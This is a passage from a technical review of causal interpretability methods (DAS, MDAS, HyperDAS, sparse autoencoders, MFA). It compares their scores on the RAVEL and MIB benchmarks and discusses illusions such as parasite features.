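Huang and colleagues also measured how often swapping the feature for one attribute changes each of the other attributes. With DAS, swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because most time zone names begin with the name of a continent. MDAS removed most of these side effects. It could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude.

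The same pairs of attributes were hard to separate with all five methods that use attribute labels or interventions, which suggests that the cause is the model rather than a particular training objective. But these methods all look for neurons or linear subspaces at a single token, and the attributes might be easier to separate elsewhere.

The causal model that Mueller and colleagues use for this task has a separate variable for each attribute and outputs the one requested in the prompt, so changing the country should not affect the language. But if the language model works out a city's language from its country in a later layer, a perfect intervention on the country would change both, and RAVEL would count the new language as an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge such "ripple effects" and regard inseparable attributes as evidence about how knowledge is organised in the language model.

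MDAS can also leave the other attributes intact by barely changing the target. On the Context split, its language feature has an Iso of 90.3 but a Cause of only 20.0. Li and colleagues encountered the same problem when they trained MDAS to isolate language in Llama-3.1-8B, where interchange intervention accuracy on held-out data was 14.3%. When they sorted the cities by which swaps succeeded, they found one group of mainly English-speaking cities and one of mainly Spanish-speaking cities. Accuracy was around 98% within each group and very low for the rest. The successes are weak evidence, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", which would also happen if the intervention did nothing.

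Separation improves with depth, at least up to the middle of the model. For the country feature, MDAS fails to generalise to new cities in the earliest layers. At layer 8, Cause is already fairly high but Iso is only about 0.5, so MDAS can transfer one city's country to another city but often changes other attributes too. Iso rises to about 0.8 at layer 16 of 32, where the Disentangle score peaks.

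### HyperDAS

MDAS intervenes at a token the researcher chooses in advance. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a hypernetwork to make this choice, a second network that sets up the intervention. The hypernetwork takes as input a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's hidden vectors for both prompts. It then selects the source token to copy from and the base token to write to, and adjusts the subspace to swap.

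When Sun and colleagues trained one hypernetwork for each entity type on Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7 and MDAS scored 76.0. A single hypernetwork for all types scored 80.7. They also tested a symmetric version, which encourages the hypernetwork to read and write a concept in the same place. The scores by type are averages of the published Cause and Iso scores.

| Type | MDAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
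|---|---|---|---|
| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

These figures are not comparable with the original 60.1 for MDAS because the target model is different, the test uses new prompts but entities seen in training, as in the Context split, and the verb data include only the past tense and the singular. Most of the gain over MDAS comes from cities and verbs.

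Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful method may insert new information into the model instead of finding what is already there. In their experiments, when the hypernetwork had access to the attribute queried in the base prompt, it learned to intervene only if this was the target attribute. That gives a high Iso score without isolating anything, so they hid the relevant part of the prompt from the hypernetwork. They also forced each source token to pair with at most one base token during testing, because the hypernetwork could otherwise succeed by writing to many tokens or blending many hidden vectors.

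One control experiment comes close to measuring the score for not intervening at all. It removed the subspace, so the hypernetwork could only replace whole vectors or leave them alone. On cities, Cause fell to 0.8 and Iso was 97.4, for an average of 49.1, apparently because the hypernetwork had learned not to intervene.

The symmetric version of HyperDAS reads and writes at the same place, which should work if HyperDAS has found where the model stores a concept. The standard version tends to read from the last token of a city's name and write to the one before it. On cities, the symmetric version does slightly better than the standard one, so HyperDAS's gain there does not depend on reading and writing at different tokens. On verbs, the symmetric version scores 33 points lower and falls below MDAS, which makes the standard version's score of 96.0 harder to interpret.

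In late layers, HyperDAS also writes to punctuation in structured prompts, where the model was not previously known to store attributes. HyperDAS may have found where the model stores this information, or it may only have learned where inserting an answer works. A high Disentangle score could result from either.

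## Does the advantage of DAS over sparse autoencoders hold up?

The SAE that Huang and colleagues tested on RAVEL scored about as well as leaving the model alone, but a linear classifier had chosen which features to intervene on. Later tests gave SAEs a better chance by choosing the features with a mask trained on intervention results.

### Tests that select SAE features by intervention

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used a small model and only two attributes, country and continent. They kept 40 cities that GPT-2 small knows and represents as a single token. For each of four public SAEs, they trained one mask to change a city's country without changing its continent, and another to do the reverse. The test swaps use the same cities as training, which makes this easier than RAVEL's Entity split.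 These are the Disentangle scores in two of the model's layers:

| Featurizer | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 54–59 | 52–57 | 44 | 39–40 |

The best SAE only matched the neurons. The others did worse, partly because of reconstruction error. When Chaudhary and Geiger put the Bloom SAE's reconstruction into layer 1 without swapping anything, the model gave the right answer only about half the time.

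Even the scores around 72 probably reflect little separation between country and continent. At layer 1, the neuron mask for country swapped 89% of the neurons. The country changed correctly in 96% of tests, but the continent stayed the same in only 46%. The mask for continent swapped 12% of the neurons. The country stayed the same in 97% of tests, but the continent changed correctly in only 48%. If nearly half of the city pairs share a continent, as these numbers suggest, swapping every neuron to change the country and none to change the continent would give about the same scores. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern. DAS scored at least 91% on both parts of every test, so GPT-2 small does have linear subspaces that separate the two attributes.

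Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with sparse autoencoders on two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using the public SAE collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The accuracy on their version of RAVEL is close to a Disentangle score. Each cell gives the average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Gemma-2 continent | Gemma-2 country | Gemma-2 language | Llama-3.1 continent | Llama-3.1 country | Llama-3.1 language |
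|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Masked SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Masked PCA directions | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Replacing the full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

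DAS leads in every column. The SAEs score higher than the neurons only in two best-layer scores on Gemma-2, by one point each. The SAEs' averages are within three points of those Muratore and Mathis obtained by swapping random subspaces. Their best-layer scores are higher, but for country and language they are at most four points above the scores from replacing the full vector.

DAS does not lead on every task in MIB. For the carry in two-digit addition on Gemma-2, it scored 31% on average and 35% in its best layer, behind masked neurons (33% and 43%) and SAEs (32% and 44%). Mueller and colleagues consider all these results to be at chance, so the order means little. They suspect tokenisation matters, because Gemma-2 splits numbers into digits while Llama-3.1 represents a two-digit number as one token. On Llama-3.1, DAS led with 65% in its best layer, against 58% for neurons and 55% for SAEs.

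The other exceptions come from multiple-choice questions, where the causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. For the letter, replacing the full vector scored 99% or 100% in the best layer of every model, usually slightly more than DAS, presumably because the vector holds little else that matters at that point. The position is harder to isolate. On simple questions about the colour of an object, DAS scored 93% for the position on Gemma-2, compared with 77% for replacing the full vector and 65% for the SAE.

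### Newer featurizers

DAS can be improved on RAVEL. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition based on MIB. One team entered the part on causal variables, with two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version reached 89% for continent and 79% each for country and language in the best layers, 6 to 15 points more than DAS. It did not improve on DAS for addition.

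Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead proposed a featurizer that learns without concept labels, as an SAE does. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides the hidden space into many regions. It approximates a vector x in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the centre of the region and z gives the vector's position along a few directions that belong to that region. A mask then selects which centres and directions to swap.

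On RAVEL, MFA scored 4 to 14 points more than the SAEs. Shafran and colleagues report that MFA narrowly beat DAS on continent, by 85.7 to 84.2 on Gemma-2 and 81.6 to 81.1 on Llama-3.1. MIB's table gives DAS 85 and 83, so the result is better described as a tie. DAS led by 1 to 8 points on country and language. On Gemma-2, MFA's scores hardly changed when the mask could select only the centres, which suggests that these attributes depend mostly on which region a city's vector lies in.

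The comparison with SAEs is not quite even, because Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on MIB's own training data for this test, while the public SAEs were trained on general text. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because PCA also learned its directions from the benchmark's data and did no better than the SAEs.

### RAVEL as a test of SAEs

Researchers also use RAVEL to compare SAEs with one another. *SAEBench* uses a trained mask to select which features to edit, and the model continues from the vector that the SAE decodes from the edited features. Among SAEs with 65,000 features, of which 40 to 200 are active at once, the Matryoshka design scored best. It is trained on nested groups of features, and the smaller groups must reconstruct the vector without the remaining features.

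Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The Disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would exceed the noise. Its two components, Cause and Iso, had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. They must have moved in opposite directions from run to run, presumably because a mask that transfers more of the target attribute also disturbs the other attributes more. Chanin therefore recommends the combined score but not its components.

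The combined score also detects a broken SAE. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of another Gemma Scope SAE, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The score is less useful for choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. The choice of variant accounted for only 25% of the variance in the score, the training seed for 26%, and changes between checkpoints of the same run for the rest. The best variant was not the same in all three sets of runs. Chanin checked some of SAEBench's other metrics on synthetic data with known features, but RAVEL can't be checked this way because it needs a real language model.

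This kind of noise is too small to explain the gap between DAS and the SAEs in MIB. A better SAE might still narrow the gap, since MIB did not include the Matryoshka design.

### Is the comparison fair to SAEs?

One objection is that DAS, unlike an SAE, trains on the concept that the benchmark tests. Mueller and colleagues accept this, find DAS's lead unsurprising, and treat its score as a target for unsupervised methods.

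Masking answers part of the objection, because it selects SAE features using the same kind of training signal that DAS receives. It also allows a fair comparison between SAE features and neurons, since neither depends on the concept until the mask is trained. On these tests, SAE features were generally no better than neurons. This is more damaging to SAEs than their loss to DAS, because the reason for training an SAE is to get better units than neurons.

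The rest of the objection still holds. A mask can only select existing coordinates, while DAS can construct new directions, as the toy network with rotated inputs required. SAE features are at a disadvantage whenever no selection of them matches the subspace that carries the concept. MFA's results suggest that a method can overcome this without concept labels, at least for continents.

The objection matters more when the goal is to discover unknown concepts. To use DAS, researchers must already suspect that the model represents an attribute, such as a city's country, and they need a causal model and suitable pairs of inputs. An SAE can find a concept that nobody thought to look for, an ability that neither RAVEL nor MIB measures. But when researchers want to find and change a known attribute and have labelled examples, the evidence favours DAS.

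SAE features that look separate may also not act independently. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) examines concepts such as sentiment and tense in texts where the researchers control how strongly the concepts correlate. Each feature tended to correspond to at most one concept, but steering the model with a feature generally affected several. A feature's correlation with a single concept therefore doesn't show that it can be used to change that concept alone, which is what RAVEL's Iso score tests.

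### Does a high score show what the model uses?

Interventions provide stronger evidence than correlations, but a flexible featurizer can create the effect researchers are looking for. In the extreme case, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

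Standard DAS avoids this problem by using a linear map, but the result matters for the non-linear methods in the shared task. Arad and colleagues call for more checks that such methods isolate concepts really in the model. The simpler of the two methods matched the more flexible one on RAVEL, which is mild evidence that flexibility alone did not produce the gain.

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), including Geiger, described an illusion that can arise even with a rotation. A made-up example with two coordinates shows how. In the vector h = (a, b), a is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate, b, is 0 for every input, but the output would change if b rose to 1. Now swap along R = (0.71, 0.71), with

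h_base = (−1, 0) and h_source = (1, 0).

The DAS formula adds (1, 1) to the base vector and gives (0, 1), so the output changes. The swap takes a difference that the model ignores and uses it to activate a direction that is inactive on normal inputs.

In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that an intervention can be faithful even if it uses a direction that later layers ignore. A genuine representation in one layer need not be perpendicular to such directions, so a correct swap may also change the activations along some of them.

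*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar illusion can occur when both directions are active in normal use. One direction distinguishes the inputs and the other influences the output, but the model does not use the first to control the second. A parasite feature connects the two directions.

To find such features, Sutter and colleagues extended DAS slightly, adding a linear map after the rotation that can stretch and tilt two of the coordinates. An ordinary DAS swap reads and writes along the same directions, so in the example above it can move b by at most half of the difference in a. The extended version can read a and write along (1, c) for any number c, which moves b by c times the difference in a, so it can amplify a small difference between inputs until the output changes.

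They first tried this on a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). In Pythia-1B, a small language model, the extended map found a feature that makes the verb depend on the subject's gender in this way.

The second case is the carry in two-digit addition, a variable researchers might well expect to find. On Llama-3.1 8B, the extended map controlled the carry more successfully than a rotation did. But when Sutter and colleagues removed its two-dimensional subspace from the residual stream, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the subspace to add, even though the subspace is enough to control the answer. It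 isn't proof because, as Sutter and colleagues note, language models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

The geometry of the subspace supports the same conclusion. Inputs with and without a carry differ along one diagonal, while the output changes along the other. But when the researchers trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, the inputs lay in the regions that produce the matching outputs.

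Sutter and colleagues showed this for addition and agreement, not for RAVEL, and with a map that goes beyond the rotations of standard DAS. They also prove that rotations can find parasite features, but only under stricter conditions. Finding one by accident is probably harder in RAVEL, because the carry has only two values, whereas a country feature has to produce the right one of many countries, including for cities not in the training data. Removing the subspace would be a useful check there too. If MDAS has found the part of the vector that the model uses to recall a city's country, removing it should reduce the model's accuracy on country questions much more than removing a random subspace of the same size.
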